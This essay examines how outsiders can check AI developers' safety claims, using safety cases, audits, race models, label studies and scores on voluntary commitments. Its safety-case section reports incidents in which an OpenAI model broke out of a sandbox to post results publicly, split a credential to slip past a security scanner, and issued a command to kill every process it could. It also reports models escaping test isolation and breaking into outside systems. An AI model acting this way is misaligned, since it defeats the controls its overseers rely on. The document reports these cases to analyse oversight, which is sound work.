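| The developer tested this version for dangerous abilities before releasing it | Dated test logs, and digital fingerprints of the tested and released files | The fingerprints match and the tests came first | Staff may have left bad results out of the logs |
| Staff could stop the model throughout development | Records of surprise halts and real ones | The halts were a fair sample of those that staff might have needed | Someone has to notice the trouble first |
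| With its safeguards on, the model is unlikely to carry out or assist a serious cyberattack | Test scores, attacks by an outside red team, and incidents during staff use | A model that behaves safely in tests will behave safely in use | Weakest link: use differs from testing |
| These subclaims cover all three principles | An outside reviewer's comparison with the text | Each principle has at least one subclaim | A subclaim may be narrower than its principle |

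The argument in the third row is the weakest part, because its conclusion could be wrong even if all the evidence is genuine. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience with a model trained to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's existing tests had missed some of the model's failures, which appeared only when staff began using it. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to block outside access, then posted the results publicly.

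In another case, a security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them later, so the scanner never received the whole credential. Each step could look acceptable by itself, and a test that examined one action at a time could easily have missed the problem.

OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of a model's actions. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gave no figures, and it described those they missed as low-severity. One of these was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. An outside reviewer might have rated that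 as more severe, so even the evidence in this branch depends partly on the developer's judgement.

The imaginary developer could respond by weakening its third subclaim, claiming only that the model is unlikely to do severe damage before a monitor detects the problem and staff intervene. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it depends heavily on the second subclaim, so a slow decision to halt the model would now undermine both.

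### Past facts, present properties, future conduct and intentions

Claims about the past are usually the easiest to settle. OpenAI says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. If it did, its computing records should show the gap, and dozens of employees would probably remember it. The truth of such a claim can't change, although a developer can lose or delete the records.

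A claim about how a system works now can become false with the next software update. For example, OpenAI says that it monitors all use of its most capable models in research. An evaluator could arrange harmless rule violations and check whether the monitoring detects them, but the result would apply only to the system as it was that day. Such a claim therefore needs a date, and someone has to repeat the check after important changes.

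A promise about future conduct can't be true or false in the same way until the time comes. People can only estimate whether the developer will keep it, based on the developer's record, what it would give up by doing so, and who could enforce the promise. In August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach "Critical", the higher danger level in its Preparedness Framework, for cyberattacks. The company was also dealing with a serious security incident, and it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The pause is some evidence that OpenAI will accept delays for safety. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the company said it wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Alignment here means that a model behaves as its developers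 intend. But OpenAI didn't state how much evidence it would need, so outsiders may learn that the run has resumed but can't judge whether the company waited long enough.

Developers can also withdraw promises, as Google did with its weapons pledge. A developer can make a promise more useful by giving it an end date or by promising several months' notice before any change.

Intentions are the hardest of the four to check. People infer them from documents and behaviour, and the same behaviour often fits several motives. A company might pause a training run because it is cautious, short of chips or worried about regulation. Even its own executives may disagree about the reason. Asking for a claim about conduct, such as a list of customers the company will not sell to, is usually more productive.

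### Claims that resist checking

Some claims, such as "No harm will occur", are hard to check even when their meaning is clear and the developer is willing to cooperate. A single serious harm would refute that claim, but no period without harm can confirm it, because it covers every future user and situation. OpenAI concedes that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". A developer can support a more limited claim, for example that a certain kind of failure happened fewer than five times in a million uses last month.

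Claims about slow effects on society raise a different problem, because it is hard to separate one product's effect from other causes. Brundage and colleagues mention concerns about digital addiction, disinformation, and changes in the quality and availability of jobs. Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot has not made it harder for young people to find work. The effect might take years to appear, and by then the developer would have replaced the model several times, employers would have used other companies' models too, and interest rates would have changed. Researchers would also struggle to find a similar group of young people whom AI had not affected. The developer could promise to give independent economists data on how employers use its products, and outsiders could check that it had done so. But the economists might still be unable to tell how many jobs the chatbot had eliminated.

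A developer with little evidence about its effects can at least say so. "We have no good evidence about our effect on employment" is less reassuring than a promise to benefit society, but readers can check it against the available research.

### Whether developers will choose the easy claims

If developers get credit only for claims that others can check, they may concentrate on those and neglect the rest. A company could keep shortening the time it takes to halt a model without examining how long its staff take to give the order. It could also publish dozens of accurate statements about data storage and none about cyberattacks. Each statement would pass an audit, but the public would form too favourable a view of the company.

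One reply is that developers don't have to be the ones who choose. Brundage and colleagues expected better methods of verification to increase the "specificity and diversity of demands" that users, policymakers and civil society can make. Once one company has shown it can measure its halt time, a legislator can ask the others for theirs, and can ask all of them for the time from first warning to halt order. Brundage and colleagues also thought verifiable claims would let these groups raise their standards for responsible development.

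A safety case also helps address this worry, because it starts from the broad claim. In the worked example, a developer with excellent halting records and no evidence about cyberattacks would have an obvious gap in its table. This helps less if the developer also decides what goes in the table, since it could leave out cyberattacks and have no gap to explain. The worry is strongest where developers write the top-level claim and review the case themselves, and weaker where a regulator or another outsider does one of those jobs.

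### How developers use safety cases

Safety cases came to AI from industries with strong regulators. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI companies to produce and share safety cases, support a network of third parties, and consider using the cases to assess compliance with future regulation.

Companies have since adopted parts of the idea in their own policies. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the leading developers' policies, Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to "acceptable levels". This is structured like a safety case, but Anthropic decides what level of risk is acceptable. The company has since begun to publish risk reports.

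In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The paper acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

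A safety case traditionally addresses whether a system is safe to deploy, so asking for one during training is a significant change. OpenAI had a strong reason to ask earlier. In July 2026, its models escaped isolation during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a safety case that covered only release would not have applied to it.

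OpenAI's November document divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may halt training or withhold the model, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI says that during research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Models used by staff can access the internet, internal messages and source code, so for them it relies more on alignment, software that blocks dangerous requests, and monitoring.

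The central argument is that if one layer of protection fails, another will prevent the damage, limit it or alert someone. In CAE terms, this depends on the subclaim that the layers don't all fail for the same reason. If each of four layers failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all four would fail together once in 10,000 times. If a single weakness could defeat them all, the rate of joint failure could be closer to one in ten. The July incident is evidence that shared weaknesses exist. The models used one internal service, which stored software packages, both to reach the internet and to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate. After the September escape, by contrast, monitoring caught what isolation had missed, and OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers.

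Most of the people who judge these arguments work for OpenAI or sit on its board. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outside testers examine the most capable models before public release, and the company publishes test results in documents called system cards. OpenAI also investigates failures of its safeguards and discloses them when it considers disclosure possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, but if staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether to publish it.

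## Why verifiable claims can earn trust

Brundage and colleagues give three reasons why AI developers should make verifiable claims. People whom AI could affect, and their representatives in government or civil society, deserve to be able to examine what developers say, so that they can avoid harm and don't miss out on benefits. If users and policymakers can tell which developers meet a standard, they can demand a higher one. And developers who can check on each other may feel less pressure to cut corners.

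Brundage and colleagues want trust in AI developers to be "well-calibrated", meaning that people's confidence in a developer matches the evidence. A good check should therefore make people trust some developers less. They worry that people who can't check any claims will go to extremes, with some relying on AI blindly and others rejecting it outright.

### How much a check should change someone's mind

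An outsider who is 60% confident that a developer follows its stated safety practice puts the odds at 1.5 to 1. To update on new evidence using Bayes' theorem, the outsider multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the developer complies divided by the chance of seeing it if the developer doesn't.

Any developer would publish "We put safety first", so the ratio for that principle is 1 and the outsider's estimate stays at 60%. Suppose an outside team inspects the developer's records, and 90% of developers that comply would pass, along with 20% of those that don't. The ratio for a pass is then 90/20, or 4.5. A pass raises the odds that the developer complies to 6.75 to 1, or about 87%.

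| Evidence | Chance if the developer complies | Chance if it doesn't | Outsider's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It publishes a principle | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| It passes the inspection | 90% | 20% | 87% |
| It fails the inspection | 10% | 80% | 16% |
| It passes an inspection that developers have learned to game | 90% | 60% | 69% |
| It fails an inspection that developers have learned to game | 10% | 40% | 27% |

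Before the original inspection, the outsider should expect a pass 62% of the time. The outsider's confidence after a pass and after a fail, weighted by the chance of each, averages exactly 60%. That is where it started, so the outsider can't expect the inspection to increase it. But the developer may already know whether it complies. If it does, the inspection will raise the outsider's confidence to about 80% on average, and if it doesn't, the inspection will lower it to about 30%. A developer that knows it complies therefore has a reason to invite the inspectors in, and one that knows it doesn't has a reason to keep them out.

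Gaming removes most of this difference. If developers learn to prepare misleading records, the averages become 65% and 52%. Honest developers lose credibility even though they pass as often as before. An outsider who hasn't heard about the gaming will still be 87% confident after a pass, though the evidence supports at most 69%.

Two people can also reason correctly from the same audit and still disagree about the company because they started with different levels of confidence. A critic who starts at 10% should reach only about 33% after a pass in the original inspection. A second inspection of the same quality would raise the critic to 69% and the first outsider to 97%, but only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Another team reading the same doctored records would add almost no evidence.

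### What silence reveals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing, as when one driver tells another that the road ahead is closed. But a careless developer wants customers to think it is careful, so it says the same things as a careful one.

George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), a paper about used cars, describes how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. In an AI version of his argument, four developers sell products that would be worth 20, 40, 60 and 80 to a customer who knew how safe they were, and each product costs 90% of its value to make. Customers who can't tell the products apart will pay only the average, 50. The two best developers, whose costs are 72 and 54, lose money and leave the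 market. The average falls to 30, which is below the next developer's cost of 36, so that developer leaves too and only the worst product remains. Real developers might instead stay in the market and spend less on safety.

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how verifiable disclosure could prevent this. If all four developers stay silent, customers value each product at 50, so the developers at 60 and 80 gain by proving their quality. Customers can then work out that a silent developer's product is worth 20 or 40, or 30 on average, so the developer at 40 discloses as well. Only the developer at 20 has no reason to disclose, and customers can infer its quality from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

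The result assumes that disclosure is free, but an audit takes staff time and may expose trade secrets. Suppose it costs 15. The developer at 80 still discloses, because it keeps 65 and would otherwise get 50. The other three then average 40, so the developer at 60 discloses to get 45. That leaves 20 and 40, with an average of 30. The developer at 40 would keep only 25 if it disclosed, so it stays silent, as does the developer at 20, and customers can't tell the two apart.

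This outcome depends on what customers assume about silent developers. If they treat every silent developer as worth 20, the developer at 40 gains by disclosing, and only the worst stays silent. If an audit cost less than 10, the developer at 40 would disclose under either assumption. Cheaper audits can therefore lead mediocre developers to disclose as well as good ones.

Real customers may not be suspicious enough for this to work. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, with or without a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. They rated the unlabelled products about the same as those with an intermediate label. If customers in the example always valued a silent developer at 50, the developer at 40 would never disclose, even for free. If disclosure cost 15, the developer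 at 60 wouldn't disclose either. But the participants had no reason to think anyone had refused a label, so people might become more suspicious once labels are common.

One developer's audit puts pressure on its competitors to raise their standards only if somebody notices that the competitors have not been audited and holds it against them. Regulators, large customers and journalists are more likely to do this than ordinary consumers.

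### Trust between competitors

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, examined why developers might need to trust one another. Safety testing takes time and money, so a careful company may lose to a careless one if the first to release a system gets the largest reward. Once one company cuts its safety work to move faster, the others have a reason to follow. They could all end up in much the same competitive positions as before, but with more dangerous systems than any of them wanted. Brundage and colleagues hoped verifiable claims would help prevent this "race to the bottom".

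Askell and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which each of two companies either keeps up its safety work or cuts it. Let *p* be the probability, in one company's view, that its rival will keep up its safety work. The company should do the same if:

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Here *a* is the company's payoff if both companies are careful, and *b* is its payoff if only it is careful. If it cuts corners, it gets *c* when the rival is careful and *d* when the rival cuts corners too. Suppose *a* = 10, *b* = 1, *c* = 9 and *d* = 4. The company should then be careful only if it is more than 75% confident that its rival will be. In the inspection example, an outsider's initial confidence of 60% is too low. A genuine pass raises it to 87%, which is enough, but a pass in the gamed inspection raises it only to 69%. A credible check could therefore lead both companies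 to be careful when they would otherwise both cut corners.

Developers are more likely to cooperate when they are more confident that their rivals will too. Four changes to the payoffs also make cooperation more likely: a larger benefit when everyone is careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a worse outcome for developers when they all cut corners. Askell and colleagues point out that regulation, liability and customers' preferences already affect these payoffs in other industries. They think this is probably why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain from reaching the market early.

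In some races, confidence that a rival will be careful isn't enough. If the payoff for cutting corners against a careful rival were 12 instead of 9, a company would do better by cutting corners whatever its rival did. Someone would have to change the payoffs, for instance by fining companies that neglect safety. Companies that compete repeatedly can also punish a rival later. But both remedies would still need verification, because somebody has to find out who cut corners.

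Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse a pessimistic case. Being first isn't always an advantage, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They also assume in their game that companies can see clearly whether a rival has cooperated. In reality, two companies might disagree about whether either had broken an agreement to "develop AI responsibly". Askell and colleagues suggest that rivals open up gradually, so that neither loses much at any stage if the other doesn't reciprocate.

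### Rivals' capabilities and rivals' safety work

Some information about rivals may make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a weaker team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winning team's system causes a disaster with a probability of one minus the team's safety level. The teams' "enmity" measures how much they mind losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

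The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | µ = 2, enmity = 1 | µ = 0.5, enmity = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the safest condition is the one in which teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When both capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend on how far ahead it is. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster if it wins. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that people also respond to their position in a race.

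The information in this model is only about what the teams can build. No team can inspect a rival's precautions before choosing its own, or promise to match them, so the model doesn't show that checking a rival's safety work is dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams, partly because it could help them agree to take more precautions, and they warn that secrecy could make this harder. An auditor might build trust while keeping a company's capabilities secret, by confirming that the company ran all the tests it promised without publishing the scores.

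It is often hard to disclose a danger without also revealing a capability. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic thereby warned the people who maintain the software, but also showed competitors what it had built. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem. A laboratory with verifiable evidence of a danger decides whether to publish it, and a rival may speed up if it concludes that the laboratory is ahead. In the model, advanced laboratories lose more when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. In the example with four developers, by contrast, the best were the first to disclose.

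We can illustrate this in Ding's model with invented numbers. Suppose 60% of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced, and the rival gains from speeding up only if the laboratory that sent the warning is at least 50% likely to be advanced. A faster rival reduces the payoff of an advanced laboratory by 40 and of any other laboratory by 20. The cost of preparing a warning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If publishing is worth 20 to the laboratory, advanced laboratories warn 10% of the time and the others 15%, and the rival speeds up after a quarter of the warnings. A subsidy that raised the value of publishing to 40 would double both rates of warning. But the rival would then speed up after half of the warnings, so it would speed up four times as often overall.

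In Ding's analysis, a laboratory's voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk, even after allowing for the rival's response, if its only reward for publishing them is a lower risk of an accident that would also harm it. Subsidies can undo this guarantee because they pay for warnings the laboratory wouldn't otherwise think worthwhile. A confidential channel to the people who can fix the problem may make each public warning less likely to speed up a rival.

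Even information about capabilities could help to slow a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change their speed of development at any time, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Each firm may hold back because it expects that speeding up would lead the other to race too. But a firm that can hide its internal models can build a lead before the other responds. For example, if safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, a firm that hides its progress for six months can gain a lead equal to three months of development at full speed.

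The effect of secrecy in this model depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is low, the firms won't hold back together, however quickly they can see each other's progress. If it is high, they can do so even when they see that progress only after a long delay. In between, they can do so only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside the companies, such as the non-profit METR, could shorten it. In the same economists' earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk is high, each firm is willing to stop only if its rival stops. If they can't monitor each other well, each waits for the other to give up first.

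The models give different results about capabilities mainly because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, so they can't respond to anything they learn later. AI companies release new systems every few months and watch each other closely, which looks more like the game Fudenberg and Koh describe. *Racing to the Precipice* may still fit the end of a race, if one company believes a final push would put it permanently ahead.

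*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers two countries that agree to restrain AI development. Their agreement can last only while each country gains more from cooperating than the necessary monitoring costs it. Each must also believe that the other would resume development if it caught a violation.

### Whether checking replaces trust

In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, and in later talks, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people should trust those who are trustworthy and refuse to trust those who aren't. She therefore thinks that more trust is the wrong goal, and that institutions should try to be trustworthy and give people evidence for judging whether to trust them. Her view is close to what Brundage and colleagues mean by calibrated trust. It also counts against the AI guidelines that recommend raising public trust through education and awareness,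 since a campaign can increase trust in a careless company as easily as in a careful one.

O'Neill is wary of constant checking, however. Her lectures criticised the targets and audits that had spread through British schools, hospitals and universities. She argued that these often measured whatever was easy to count and distracted professionals from their real work, and compared them to pulling up plants to check their roots. An AI company's safety staff might similarly spend months preparing records for auditors instead of looking for dangers. O'Neill preferred what she called intelligent accountability, in which independent people who understand the work judge it and explain their judgement to others.

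Brundage and colleagues count confidence based on evidence as a kind of trust. Their definition avoids the objection, which some people raise, that a person who checks everything isn't trusting at all. In 1995, the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman influentially defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone, whether or not one can monitor them. By that standard, an inspector who verifies every claim has replaced trust with control, and Ronald Reagan's slogan about arms treaties with the Soviet Union, "trust but verify", would be close to a contradiction.

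The objection is strongest in personal relationships. Someone who reads a partner's private messages may damage the relationship even if the messages are innocent. Most people have no such relationship with an AI company, and they need it to behave reliably. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites because they distrusted each other, and the inspections made agreement possible anyway.

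Verification doesn't eliminate the need for ordinary trust. Avin and colleagues point out that trust in people depends on their motives and integrity, while trust in machines depends mainly on competence and reliability. Their proposals mostly don't address motives. Even if a company passed every available check, the public would still have to guess how it would behave in situations nobody had thought to test.

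### Experiments with seals and labels

Certification doesn't reliably make people trust AI more. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people and a survey of a census-representative sample of 302 people in Switzerland. Labels increased participants' trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports an online study whose plan the researchers had registered in advance. Seals had no general effect on trust, but they did increase it among people who trusted the institution that issued them. This supports the argument by Avin and colleagues that an audit is only as credible as the auditor.

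Participants in the seal study most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood these seals least. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, tested whether people respond to mathematical proof. They asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. Some had a human adviser, and the rest had an automated one with either no assurance, a certificate from a reliable agency, or a formal proof that it took the customer's investment preferences into account. Participants later learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed.

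The type of assurance had almost no effect on trust, but the result of the investment affected it substantially. A single gain or loss is weak evidence about an adviser, because luck affects every investment. The proof was much stronger evidence, but only that the adviser respected the customer's preferences, so people who cared mainly about returns could reasonably have ignored it. Specialists might also respond differently from these participants, and Avin and colleagues expect better evidence about developers to inform employees, investors, courts and regulators as well as users.

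People may find a rating that shows degrees of trustworthiness more useful than a simple seal. In Pfeuffer's experiment, a better traffic-light rating increased people's trust in a product, their intention to use it, and the price they thought it was worth, but it didn't change their opinion of the brand. This is a problem for developers who hope certifying one product will improve their whole company's reputation. However, the brands were imaginary, and people had no other information about them.

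Warnings can also change what people think of a system more than what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. A label warning of this tendency reduced their moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations, which is a small effect. A randomly chosen person who saw the warning would be less trusting than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the label did nothing. The labels had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced people.

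It isn't clear that people care who certifies AI systems. When Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues interviewed people about AI labels for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), opinions were divided between certification by the developer and certification by a third party. If the developer awards its own label and nobody can check how, the label is just another claim the developer could make whether or not it was true.

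Certification may also make people less careful. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Certificates initially increased their trust and made them less vigilant, but these effects faded once they had used the system. Experience can correct misplaced trust when a system makes frequent, visible mistakes, but it helps much less with rare, severe failures, because people could use the system for years without seeing one.

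## Scoring developers against their public commitments

The easiest way to check a developer is to turn one of its public promises into a list of yes-or-no questions and look for the answers in what the company has published. Researchers can do this without the company's permission or access to its systems.

Developers have mostly been scored against voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires. In July 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments covered testing products before release, protecting systems from theft and misuse, and earning public trust. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept them.

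### How a promise becomes a score

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They worked roughly as follows:

1. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One is the promise to include AI systems in "existing bug bounty programs".
2. They wrote criteria for a yes or a no. To get credit for "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.
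3. They collected what each company had published by the end of 2024, including blog posts, research papers and safety policies, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each company controlled the evidence about itself.
4. Two of the researchers separately gave each company a 1 or a 0 on each indicator, with a source and a quotation to justify it. A 1 meant that the documents showed the company had done what it promised.
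5. All four researchers discussed the disagreements, then published every final score with the reasons for it.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. If each had assigned 1s at random to 53% of the pairs, the share in the final results, they would have agreed about half the time, so their actual agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments. They were also still refining their criteria as they scored, so another team using the finished rubric might agree more often.

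### How the 16 companies scored

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
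| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Test models with internal and external red teams | 3 | 35% |
| Help to address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
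| Protect model weights | 3 | 23% |

No commitment scored lower than the one on securing model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. Palantir, a data analytics company, accounts for the whole difference because it scores zero in one count and full marks in the other. With only 16 companies, one company can move an average by six points, so the small gaps in the table mean little.

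The highest average is also misleading. Half of the companies had no models that produced audio or images, and most of these received full scores for marking such content even though they had none to mark. The eight companies that had such models averaged about 84%, which is still the best result.

Every company got credit for reporting what its models could do, which most would have done anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, which they did through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI.

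The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The gap doesn't show that joining the forum or signing the commitments made a company more careful. Wang and colleagues also found that the first group of signatories outscored the second, and suggest that those companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better. They call for companies to report what they changed because of a commitment, which the scores don't measure.

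### What a low score can mean

A score of zero may mean that a company broke its promise, or only that it didn't publish evidence of keeping it. Companies promised to disclose information in only one of the eight commitments, public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored zero on all of them.

A zero should worry an outsider more when a company that kept the promise would probably have scored a 1. Suppose an outsider is 60% confident that a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal its model weights. Companies have some reason to keep quiet about security, so assume that only 30% of those with such a programme describe it publicly, and that companies without one always score zero. A zero should then lower the outsider's confidence only to 51%. Now suppose the promise was to publish safety evaluations, and that the scorers find published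 evaluations 95% of the time. A zero should then lower the outsider's confidence from 60% to 7%.

However, the need for secrecy doesn't justify every score of zero on security. At least one company met each of the three indicators for model weights, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping anyone steal the weights.

It can also be unclear whether a promise applied. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then available. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its main model at the end of 2024, but a company could object that the text it had signed did not cover that model.

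High scores need as much caution as low ones, because they rest on the company's own account. A company that falsely described a security programme in enough detail would get the point. Companies also get credit for any constructive step, even if their other practices undermine it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation.

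The scorers didn't accept everything the companies said about themselves. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme as evidence that it had kept its promise on outside reporting, but got no credit because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta said it had shared information by publishing material about its models. The scorers counted that as public reporting, because information sharing required something beyond public disclosure.

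Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company had kept them. They also recommend fitting commitments to each company, since a company that hardly develops models has few weights to protect. Finally, they want companies to report on their progress, for instance six months after signing. Anthropic already had a web page that listed its voluntary commitments and what it had done about each. Such a page makes a company's claims easier to find and dispute, though it doesn't prove that they are true.

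### Scoring transparency itself

Wang and colleagues based their method on *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores developers only on how much they disclose. Its 100 indicators cover the data and computing power used to build a model, the model's abilities and risks, and how people use it after release. A zero is much less ambiguous in this index than in Wang and colleagues' method, because the index is meant to measure disclosure.

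Ten developers averaged 37 out of 100 in the first edition. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers contacted 19 developers and received reports from 14. The average rose to 58, with gains of six or seven points in each of the three areas. But *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the average had fallen to 40.

Part of this rise and fall could come from changes in the index. The number of developers grew from 10 to 14 between the first two editions, and developers that agree to fill in a report may be more open than those that refuse. The researchers also said at the start that they would adjust the indicators as the technology changed. The 18-point fall would be stronger evidence of growing secrecy if the same companies had answered the same questions in both years.

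The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 index ranked in the middle, whereas forum members took the top six places in the White House study. The researchers suggest that major companies want to avoid ranking embarrassingly low but have little reason to be highly transparent. The 2025 edition also reports that companies tend to publish their evaluation results but say much less about their methods or third-party involvement. As a result, outsiders often learn that a model passed a test but can't repeat the test themselves.

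### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati companies as well as most of the large American ones. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out the level of risk the company would consider intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

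The promise to publish a framework is easy to check because it has a deadline and produces a public document. In March 2025, the evaluator METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Ten of them were among the 16 original signatories, so six signatories still had no policy that METR counted about a month after the deadline. xAI met the deadline only with a draft. It promised a revised version within three months, missed that date, and published the framework in August 2025.

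This tells outsiders little about whether the frameworks are good. Each company sets its own threshold for intolerable risk and usually measures the risk itself, so a company with a high threshold could easily keep the promise. Checking whether a company would abandon a model is harder still, because the occasion might never arise, or might arise without outsiders knowing.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

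On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed another set of voluntary commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the 2023 set but did not sign this one. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord isn't limited to systems that surpass humans.

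Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises its four commitments:

1. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
2. An internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
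3. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board should oversee all this and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The accord followed incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped their test environments. It is narrower than the 2023 commitments but more specific about who should do the checking. However, none of its four commitments requires a company to publish anything. The auditor reports to the company's board, so researchers scoring companies against the accord from public documents would face the same problem as Wang and colleagues.

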